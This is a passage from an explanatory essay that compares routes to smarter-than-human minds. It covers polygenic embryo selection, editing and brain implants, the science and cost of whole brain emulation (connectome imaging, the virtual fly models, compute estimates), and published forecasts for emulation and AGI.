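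The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, is more sceptical. Gusev cites a sibling study in which common variants accounted for 14% of the variation in IQ. He treats that as the upper limit for any score of this type and calculates a maximum gain of six points from choosing among ten embryos. The corrected 2026 result is already slightly above this limit, perhaps because the earlier study also relied on imperfect tests. Gusev adds that one person's results typically differ by eight points between two tests a month apart, so parents could easily fail to notice any benefit. This variation matters less for a whole population, because random differences between tests average out and the average gain remains.

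The bigger problem is that few patients have ten healthy embryos. Branwen puts the typical number at about five, and some of those are lost in freezing or fail to implant. Using records from two groups of IVF patients, Branwen estimated that the three-point gain of 2016 would shrink to 0.4 or 0.7 points. If the same losses apply to the 2026 score, its seven-point gain would shrink to one or two. Young, fertile women would do better than these patients, but they have less reason to go through IVF.

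Selection might also have side effects, because many variants influence several traits at once. When the 2026 score was tested against 20 psychological traits in American children, the links found were mostly favorable, such as fewer ADHD symptoms, and there was no increase in autistic traits. There is almost no direct evidence from children born after selection. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, not births. The first child screened this way was born in 2020, so no one will know for years how these children turn out as adults.

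### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. They expected much larger effects from combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. An unlimited supply of eggs would let a couple choose from hundreds of embryos, for a gain of roughly 12 to 15 points using the 2026 score, according to the table. Larger gains require several generations of selection.

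In iterated embryo selection, technicians choose the embryos with the best scores, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into new eggs and sperm, and cross these to make the next set of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom assumed the eggs and sperm would mature within six months, so ten rounds might take five years instead of two or three centuries. Only the embryos of the last round would become children. The process needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people who raise them. Branwen guesses a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million, though it could spread the cost over many children.

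Benson-Tilsen thinks current genetic knowledge is already good enough. If the correlation between a person's genetic score and IQ is one third, raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. A related technique, which selects cells as they divide to form eggs or sperm, might do this in a few months for about $100,000, if someone can make it work.

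A 50-point gain would take an average child to an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches. With the correlation of 0.448 reported in 2026, the gain would be 67 points, well short of the seven-SD target. Reaching that target would take a better polygenic score, exceptionally able donors, or nearly 16 SDs of selection. The arithmetic also assumes that effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up in genomes unlike any that has existed. Farmers have bred chickens that grow several times faster than their 1950s ancestors, which suggests that effects can keep adding up for a long way, though many of those chickens have bad legs and weak hearts.

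The main obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is restoring the correct epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have their own patterns of marks, and for about a hundred human genes, only the mother's copy or only the father's copy should be active. When these marks are wrong, children can have serious disorders of growth or brain development. Cells often lose or scramble their marks after months in a dish. Benson-Tilsen suggests that scientists might avoid part of the problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm.

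Japanese researchers led by Katsuhiko Hayashi grew working mouse eggs from skin cells in 2016, though very few of the embryos became pups. Human work is much less advanced. In 2025 a team in Oregon moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made them discard half their chromosomes. Of 82 such eggs, about 9% developed for six days after fertilisation, all with abnormal chromosomes. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* quotes the prediction site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first birth from a stem-cell-derived egg or sperm is 2033. Even then, iterated selection would need the process to work many times in a row, and errors could build up with each round.

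### Editing embryos

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain would not depend on how many embryos a couple had. But it requires more precise knowledge than selection does. A variant can be useful in a polygenic score merely because children usually inherit it along with a nearby variant that affects the brain, whereas editing has to change the variant that has the effect. Most single edits would add only a small fraction of an IQ point, so a large gain would take hundreds of them, and each carries some risk of damaging the DNA elsewhere.

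In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos in which he had tried to edit a single gene. The edits did not match the natural variant he meant to copy, and a court later sent him to prison. *Heritable polygenic editing*, a 2025 analysis, predicts that editing many variants in human embryos will become feasible within three decades, and calculates that a fairly small number of edits could greatly reduce the risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's. Intelligence is a harder target because it depends on many more variants, each with a small effect.

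Cloning would not require a list of variants. Branwen estimates that cloning a very able donor could produce a child three or four SDs above average, but he expects almost nobody to do it because many countries ban it and few people would want it.

### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The main difficulty for gene editing is delivery, because an editor would have to cross the blood-brain barrier and reach billions of neurons. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed for his particular mutation, but it made a single correction in the liver, the easiest organ to reach. Another difficulty is that many genes that affect intelligence act before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for editing adult brains is two or three SDs, but no experiment on people supports any figure.

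Algernon's law applies most directly to drugs. A 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved healthy adults' scores on mental tests by about 0.2 SD, and modafinil by about 0.1 SD. The drugs may not help at all with harder problems. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a puzzle about packing the most valuable items into a bag. On stimulants they worked longer and made more moves, but chose their moves less well. People who did well without a drug often got worse, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to raise the top of the range. The food supplement creatine once seemed promising, and *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that Branwen would not have been surprised by a gain of three IQ points. A 2023 trial with 123 people suggested a gain of one to two and a half points, but could not rule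 out zero.

Brain implants can restore abilities that patients have lost. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with motor neurone disease could speak again through a computer, with up to 97% of words correct, using 256 electrodes in his brain. Bostrom argued in 2014, according to *SRG 4*, that implants were unlikely to lift healthy people far above the normal range, because surgery is risky and our eyes and ears already take in information faster than we can think about it. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in using implants to link distant brain areas, or two people's brains. Linking areas within one brain would probably take more than a million connections to make a major difference, while present devices have fewer than ten thousand and kill some of the neurons around them. Linking two brains might take about a hundredth as many, but it is unclear how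 much better the pair would be at solving hard problems.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child selected as an embryo in 2030 would be a 25-year-old researcher in about 2055. If laboratories needed ten years to get from a first birth in 2033 to safe iterated selection, the first adults from that method would start work in the late 2060s. Children edited in the mid-2050s would start work around 2080. Better schools or AI tutors might save a few years, but much of the delay is the time a human brain takes to mature.

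The number of people enhanced matters as well as the date. Branwen doubts that IVF will ever account for more than about 10% of American births. Suppose it reached that share, about 360,000 children a year, and that these children would otherwise have averaged an IQ of 110. If selection gave them 5.5 points each, about 5,300 more children a year would grow up to score above 145, roughly doubling the national figure. If losses cut the gain to 1.5 points, the increase would be about 1,100. Either increase would benefit science but would fall far short of producing many people seven SDs above the mean.

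Demand for embryo selection could grow quickly. An EA Forum post cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of selecting embryos for intelligence, and adds that opinion of IVF was similarly poor until the first IVF baby was born in 1978. But even with wider approval, children born from selected embryos would take just as long to grow up.

Advocates and sceptics therefore disagree more about how much time there is than about genetics. Benson-Tilsen thinks the world probably has long enough for a generation of enhanced children to grow up. Many forecasters disagree. The forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI in about 2028, before the child in the example would be conceived. If Sentinel is right, governments would have to hold AI back for decades before embryo selection could help people prepare for it. Benson-Tilsen replies that a delay is useful only if people have a plan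 for the extra time, and regards raising more capable humans as that plan.

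## What does emulating a human brain require, and how far has the work got?

Emulation would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, because a copy of an adult's brain would start out with everything the adult knew. The obstacle is the size of the job. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, in a volume of about 1.2 litres. A team would have to preserve the brain, image it, trace every neuron and synapse, work out how each one behaves, run a model of it all on a computer and check the model against the original. Researchers have managed the first three steps for a worm and a fruit fly, but nobody has completed all six for any animal.

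### Preserving and imaging the tissue

Preservation is the best-developed step. Laboratories that map brains already fix the tissue with aldehydes, chemicals that lock its proteins in place, and the same treatment works on human brains. But the later steps destroy the tissue, so a team that finds out afterwards that it should have recorded some protein can't get that data from the same brain.

Scanners that leave a living brain unharmed are much too coarse to trace synapses, which takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Functional MRI resolves about a tenth of a millimetre, nearly 7,000 times coarser. Two-photon microscopes can pick out single cells, but only in the outermost millimetre or so of the brain.

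Nearly every existing connectome comes from electron microscopy, which uses a beam of electrons to photograph slices of brain tissue about 30 nanometres thick. The pictures show the outlines of cells and synapses clearly. But they don't distinguish between different receptors, the proteins that respond to chemical signals from other neurons, so they reveal little about how a synapse behaves.

In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's contents apart evenly. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, a detail 20 nanometres wide grows to 320, which a light microscope can see. At that expansion, a whole human brain would swell to about five cubic metres. Technicians can also add glowing antibodies that stick to particular proteins, so one set of images can show both the wiring and some of the chemistry.

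Zanichelli and colleagues describe two expansion microscopy systems, one detailed and one fast. LICONN imaged mouse cortex finely enough to trace every neuron in the sample, but took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. ExA-SPIM captures image data 56 times as fast and has scanned whole mouse brains in a day per colour. However, its resolution of about 250 nanometres blurs neighbouring fibres together. Nobody has combined LICONN's detail with ExA-SPIM's speed. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk estimated how long scanning a human brain would take with and without that combination.

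| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | 10 nm or better | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth |
| Tissue per microscope per year | About 6 mm³ | 1.3 mm³ now, perhaps 75 mm³ with faster optics |
| Microscope-years for a human brain | 190,000 | 900,000 now, perhaps 16,000 with faster optics |
| Rough cost of scanning a human brain | $100 billion | $4 billion with faster optics |
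| Molecular detail | One or two proteins per slice | About 20 proteins, over several rounds of staining |

The $4 billion is the price of 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each, enough to finish the imaging in a year. It doesn't include tracing the neurons, and each extra round of staining would add imaging time.

### Tracing neurons and synapses

The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and a single false join can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. People therefore check the results, and until recently their wages made up most of the budget.

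In an early trial on a fruit fly, reconstructing one neuron took 11.2 hours on average. The FlyWire project, which published the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain in 2024, checked about 140,000 neurons in 33 person-years, or less than half an hour each. Human neurons are larger and more tangled. Experts who corrected part of a cubic millimetre of human cortex needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that pace, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million working years.

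The cost per neuron of mapping a brain has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, which a British team traced by hand and published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), extends the trend to about $1 by 2030 and compares it with budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Those budgets allow about $14 per neuron for a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, and less than $1.20 for a human.

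That trend line includes species with very different amounts of brain tissue per neuron. A larval zebrafish has about 800 cubic micrometres for each neuron, and a human has about 14,000. Since imaging costs depend on volume, a laboratory that could map a fish for $1 a neuron might still pay well over $10 a neuron to map a human brain.

Estimates of the time and cost of mapping a mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, reported that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million, and checking would add $7–21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), now estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to three advances. The first is expansion microscopy. The second is a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that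 makes neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins, giving each cell a colour code that helps software match its fragments. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces and checks neurons with far fewer errors.

The lower figure is a projection from small samples. E11 Bio demonstrated its colour codes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. PATHFINDER processes 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, so a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. That time alone would cost more than $100 million if each hour needed a paid proofreader. The largest piece of mouse brain imaged and traced so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 people had checked the output fibres of only about 1,700 of them. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives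 a more cautious estimate of 10 to 15 years for the whole mouse brain.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A perfect connectome would give the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that much would still be unknown, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

The simplest models that use such a table treat every neuron as a leaky bucket. Incoming signals raise its voltage, V, which drains away when they stop. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and starts again from rest. Between firings,

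τ × dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V_rest) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ.

Here sⱼ is the signal from neuron j, τ sets how slowly the voltage drains, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection. The connectome gives Aᵢⱼ, but the model requires wᵢⱼ. If neuron 1 makes ten synapses onto a cell and neuron 2 makes two, a modeller who only counts synapses will give neuron 1 five times as much influence. If each of neuron 2's synapses is ten times as strong as each of neuron 1's, neuron 2 has twice as much influence as neuron 1.

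No one has emulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though it has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. A 2023 experiment helps explain why. Researchers switched on worm neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

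One remedy is to record a living brain and adjust the unknown strengths until the model matches the recording. But no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, fast enough to catch every firing. In larval zebrafish, which are transparent, microscopes can follow about 80% of the brain at roughly one frame a second. In mice, the most neurons recorded at once is about a million, between 1% and 2% of the brain, at two frames a second. Light scatters in tissue, so the deeper parts of a mouse or human brain are out of reach. Different sets of strengths can also produce the same activity, so researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes to tell them apart.

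Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and using those rules to infer mammalian neurons' behaviour from their shape and chemistry. Some evidence suggests this could work. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained it to detect motion in film clips by adjusting the unknown properties of each cell type. The model then reproduced known responses of real neurons without having been trained on recordings of them. Motion vision was a favourable case, because the circuit repeats hundreds of times across the eye and scientists already knew its function, which they don't for most human circuits.

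### Signalling in milliseconds, learning over days

A model could get the fast behaviour of every neuron right and still fail as a copy of a person. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, and biologists have had good equations describing this for decades. Over a few seconds, busy synapses become temporarily stronger or weaker. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new synapses and removes others. Most brain models leave out these slower changes and keep every connection fixed.

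A model with fixed connections can't form lasting memories. At any moment its state consists mainly of its neurons' voltages, V, and its connection strengths, w. Suppose the emulated tax accountant meets a new client, who gives his name. The sound changes V, and circulating activity may hold the name for some seconds, as when someone repeats a phone number under their breath. Then other thoughts replace it. If w has stayed the same, the model has kept no trace of the meeting, and the next day she will ask his name again. In her living brain, the activity would also have changed the connections, by some rule of the form

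change in wᵢⱼ = F(activity of i, activity of j, local chemistry).

When she next saw the client, the altered connections would help to bring back his name.

Nobody knows F well enough. In one rule that biologists have found in the laboratory, a synapse strengthens if neuron j fires just before neuron i and weakens if it fires just after. It is unclear how well such rules describe a brain during ordinary activity. Microscopes fine enough to resolve every synapse work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow the same synapses for a week.

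The chemistry also matters a lot. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair memory formation, and so does lack of sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly at first and then change over months, much as long-term medication can change a person's mood and habits. Errors in the fast signals probably matter less, since people can lose much brain tissue and still speak and reason.

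The 2026 memo suggests finding the rules of plasticity by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways and then killing them to measure what changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Each batch of cells needs one to three months to mature. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, so finding the rules could cost much less than the scan, or more than it. Most of this would be a one-off expense, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules for changing it.

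### What the worm and fly models reproduce

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed simulation of the worm's muscles and nervous system. The virtual worm can crawl, but signals run only from its neurons to its body, so it can't react to what it touches or smells. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine electrical detail, along with 96 muscles, and its virtual worm zigzags towards food as a real one does. The team had to adjust the model's synapses until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. The synapses then stay fixed, so the virtual worm can't learn to avoid a smell it associates with harm, as a real worm can.

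Another approach trains a neural network to predict neural activity from recordings, without using the wiring. A network trained on data from 284 worms could forecast activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The results suggest that forecasting nine times as far ahead would need recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The best evidence that wiring carries a lot of information comes from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the FlyWire connectome into a network of leaky-bucket neurons, all with the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection to

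wᵢⱼ = W × (+1 or −1) × Aᵢⱼ,

where the sign depends on whether neuron j seems to excite or inhibit its targets. W is a single number for the whole brain, and it was the only one they had to fit. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

They then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and which ones the fly needed for feeding or grooming. They compared the predictions with experiments in which researchers recorded neurons in real flies, silenced them or switched them on with light. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct, even though the model has only one adjustable number. However, most of the tests concerned two circuits that biologists already understood well and that run fairly directly from sensation to movement. The model's neurons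 are also silent until stimulated, and it has no hunger, hormones or learning, so it can't reproduce how a fly's response to sugar changes after a meal.

### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand, stops to groom itself, finds a piece of banana and eats it. Beside it, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up. The company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

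Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team, which included Shiu, connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The team calls the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative" because that activity has little effect on what the fly does.

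*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the demonstration, argues that the brain model contributes much less than viewers would assume. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command to walk into coordinated steps. Eon's model has none of these neurons. The essay suggests that a short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video.

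The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body, trained a network to translate worm signals into leg movements, and got the fly to walk. A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. Other neuroscientists told The Transmitter that such projects should test whether a randomly wired network does just as well, a comparison Eon had not published. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and said he might prefer to call the fly an embodied model or a digital twin. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who advises Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

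The demonstration still has some value, because it shows that a brain model and a body can run together in a loop, and it shows where the connection between them is weakest. A newer connectome of a male fly may help, since it includes the nerve cord. Its release led to a burst of videos in which virtual flies played computer games. Mineault examined those with published code and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the best-known video said that its fly had learned a single song and could not play others.

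A better test would examine the model's internal activity. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, argues that researchers should check whether the simulated neurons reproduce known patterns, such as the rhythms that drive walking. Zebrafish may offer the best chance to do this. Google and its partners recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larval fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and are now mapping the same fish's wiring. Modellers will be able to build a model of the brain from the wiring and part of the recording, then check whether it predicts the rest of the recording.

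### Mice and humans

No one has modelled a whole mouse brain from its real wiring. The Allen Institute's model of a column of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons, with connections inferred from statistics instead of a traced map. It reproduced many measured responses, but a later study found that it got the flow of current between layers wrong until researchers changed its connections.

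Some simulations of human brains are much larger but contain far less information about the brain they represent. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members. It gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, whereas a brain with 170 trillion synapses would average about 2,000. The simulation showed that computers can handle that many neurons. It could not have contained the person's memories, because an MRI scan doesn't detect individual synapses.

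A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick covers "digital twins", models of a particular living brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. According to the university's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, the review ranks these models by how finely and completely researchers can measure the brain and how often they can update the data, and gives less weight to the number of simulated neurons. Mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond present technology and budgets, so the reviewers recommend combining detailed maps of small regions with general statistics on cell types and an MRI scan of the individual. The resulting model might help doctors predict how a patient's epilepsy will respond to surgery, but it would not be an emulation capable of doing the patient's job.

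A full emulation would be hard to check, because making it destroys the original. A team could record a volunteer's brain activity, memories and decisions beforehand, build the emulation without some of those records, and see whether it predicts them. This would test the emulation's first days much better than its later years, since nobody would know how the original person would have changed.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars, a mouse $1 billion or more, and a human $10 billion or more. These are rough orders of magnitude. The human figure is consistent only with the cheaper scanning estimates, because mapping the brain at even $1 a neuron would alone cost $86 billion.

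### What an emulation would cost to run

The 2026 memo bases its estimate of running costs on one of the designs that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed. In that design, each neuron has five sections with separate voltages, and the program updates everything 10,000 times a second. In plain terms, the calculation is as follows.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion × 3.45 million operations a second | 3 × 10¹⁷ a second |
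| Synapses | 170 trillion × 80,000 operations a second | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ a second |
| Chips for the arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 67 trillion operations a second per chip | About 209,000 |

The chip is Nvidia's H100, a standard processor for AI since 2022.

Nearly all of that arithmetic is unnecessary. If the average neuron fires about once a second, a synapse receives no signal in almost all of the 10,000 steps. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives needs about 100 operations a second per synapse instead of 80,000. By the memo's estimate, about 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic, even with plasticity added.

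Memory becomes the limit instead, because the computer must store the state of every synapse, active or not. At about 20 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up roughly 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need more than 40,000 of them. The memo assumes that programmers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, so its central estimate is 20,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if run continuously.

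According to the memo, the emulation would probably run at one to five times the speed of a living brain. Each chip would need about 11 microseconds (millionths of a second) to update its 4.3 million neurons, and each update would cover 100 microseconds of the brain's time. At five times human speed, the chips would have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for exchanging signals, but at ten times they would have only 10, which is too short even for the updates. At one to five times human speed, an hour of the emulated person's thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000.

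These figures depend most on how much the computer must store about each synapse. If learning depends on the state of many different proteins there, a faithful model might need 200 bytes per synapse instead of 20, which would make it cost ten times as much. Deleting weak synapses saves money only if the person survives it, and nobody has tested that on a realistic brain model. Better hardware would reduce the number of chips needed. About 7,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold what the memo's central estimate puts on 20,000 H100s, although each costs more to rent.

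A version that needs much less computing power might also be possible. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance on mental tasks, hundreds of times fewer than the memo's design uses. Programmers might get closer to that figure by training a smaller network to imitate the full emulation. Imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour would probably be fairly easy, but to show that the smaller network would also learn and change as the person would over several years, programmers might first have to run the full emulation for that long.

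## Which is likely to come first?

Training has already improved human thinking a little, so better-trained minds came first if any improvement counts. Strong enhancement and a human emulation that can learn are both still far off. Several people have published predicted dates for emulation, but for strong enhancement there is little beyond calculations based on how long children take to grow up. Many forecasters expect AGI before either.

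### Forecasts for emulation

Schons gives the most detailed recent estimate in the Asimov Press essay. Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. Schons calls these dates optimistic and adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date into the 2090s. AI would speed up some of the work, but Schons doubts that the gains would multiply through dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry.

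The first human emulation on this timetable would be a generic brain pieced together from many people's data, without any particular person's memories. It might also be unable to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets Schons's milestone as a model with fixed connections, which would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Schons's essay is ambiguous on this point, because it lists plasticity among the parts that any emulation needs. Either way, an emulation that could hold a job would arrive no earlier than the date Schons gives, and perhaps much later.

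The Allen Institute said in May 2026 that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". This estimate is not independent support, because one of the institute's scientists worked with Schons on the State of Brain Emulation report.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, took a more formal approach. Emulation needs enough affordable computing power, a good enough scanner and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Sandberg's model draws a random date for each from a range he thought reasonable, and emulation arrives with the last of them:

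arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. It arrived by 2053 in a quarter of these runs and by 2080 in three quarters, but before 2040 in only 2.4%. In 20% of all runs, computers never became cheap enough for emulation. Including those runs would move the median to about 2070. Sandberg advised taking the results with "a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses.

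The results are sensitive to assumptions about computer prices. An earlier version used different historical data and had a median of 2059, but in 51% of its runs the hardware never became good enough. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected that computing costs in the model stop falling permanently by about 2040, which he found wildly implausible.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the scenarios in Sandberg's later version. That now looks too pessimistic, because the largest AI companies already have many times the 20,000 chips in the 2026 memo's central estimate. If hardware is no longer the obstacle, the date depends mainly on neuroscience, which Sandberg thought the hardest part to estimate. Neuroscientists also disagree about what a scan would have to record. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie,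 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but there was no consensus on which specific features matter.

Speakers at the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023 disagreed even more widely. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He thought a team could scan every synapse in a year for less than $100 million. The 2026 memo estimates that the scan would cost about $4 billion, even with faster microscopes that nobody has yet built. Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. One working group proposed a computer model of the brain that would include its non-neuronal cells, and expected it to take 50 years. The organisers informally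 polled participants about when AGI would arrive, but reported no poll on emulation.

### Why prediction markets are a poor guide to distant dates

On the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) has a median answer of November 2073 from 173 forecasters, with a range from 2042 to 2207. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, about 19 traders give an 80% probability in *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*. About six traders in *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* give a 34% probability to an upload by 2040, which is fourteen times Sandberg's figure.

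Prediction markets work best when questions settle soon, because traders who were wrong lose money and those who were right have more to bet next time. Suppose a real-money market sold a contract that paid $1 in 2100 if someone had emulated a human brain by then. A trader who was certain it would happen, and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, should pay only about three cents for it today. The price would depend far more on interest rates than on neuroscience. Play money avoids the lost interest, and Metaculus forecasters don't bet at all, but they have little reason to work hard on a question scheduled to resolve in 2300. Nobody has a track record on fifty-year forecasts, so we can't identify the forecasters who are good at them.

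The wording of the questions causes more trouble. The 80% market pays out only if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that the uploaded person is still the same person, so a trader who is confident about the technology might still bet no. In Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, the creator had to explain, after people had bet, how the market would resolve if an emulation came first and another form of AGI soon afterwards, and offered refunds to anyone the wording had misled.

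AI forecasters may eventually do better on this question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Questions about which technology will come first are often conditional.

The sites' forecasts of which will come first agree with other evidence, so they deserve a little more weight than the forecasts of when. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), with 434 forecasters, gives a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. One trader in the Manifold discussion put the chance at about 3%. Either figure implies that AGI is very likely to come first.

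### Forecasts for AGI

The shortest timelines among prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

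Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They infer from these figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

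The group published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, with superintelligence arriving in late 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that the group moved the date to 2034 that December. Within a year it had brought its forecasts most of the way back. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes quickly, but it means nobody should plan around a single year.

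Others are less confident about 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

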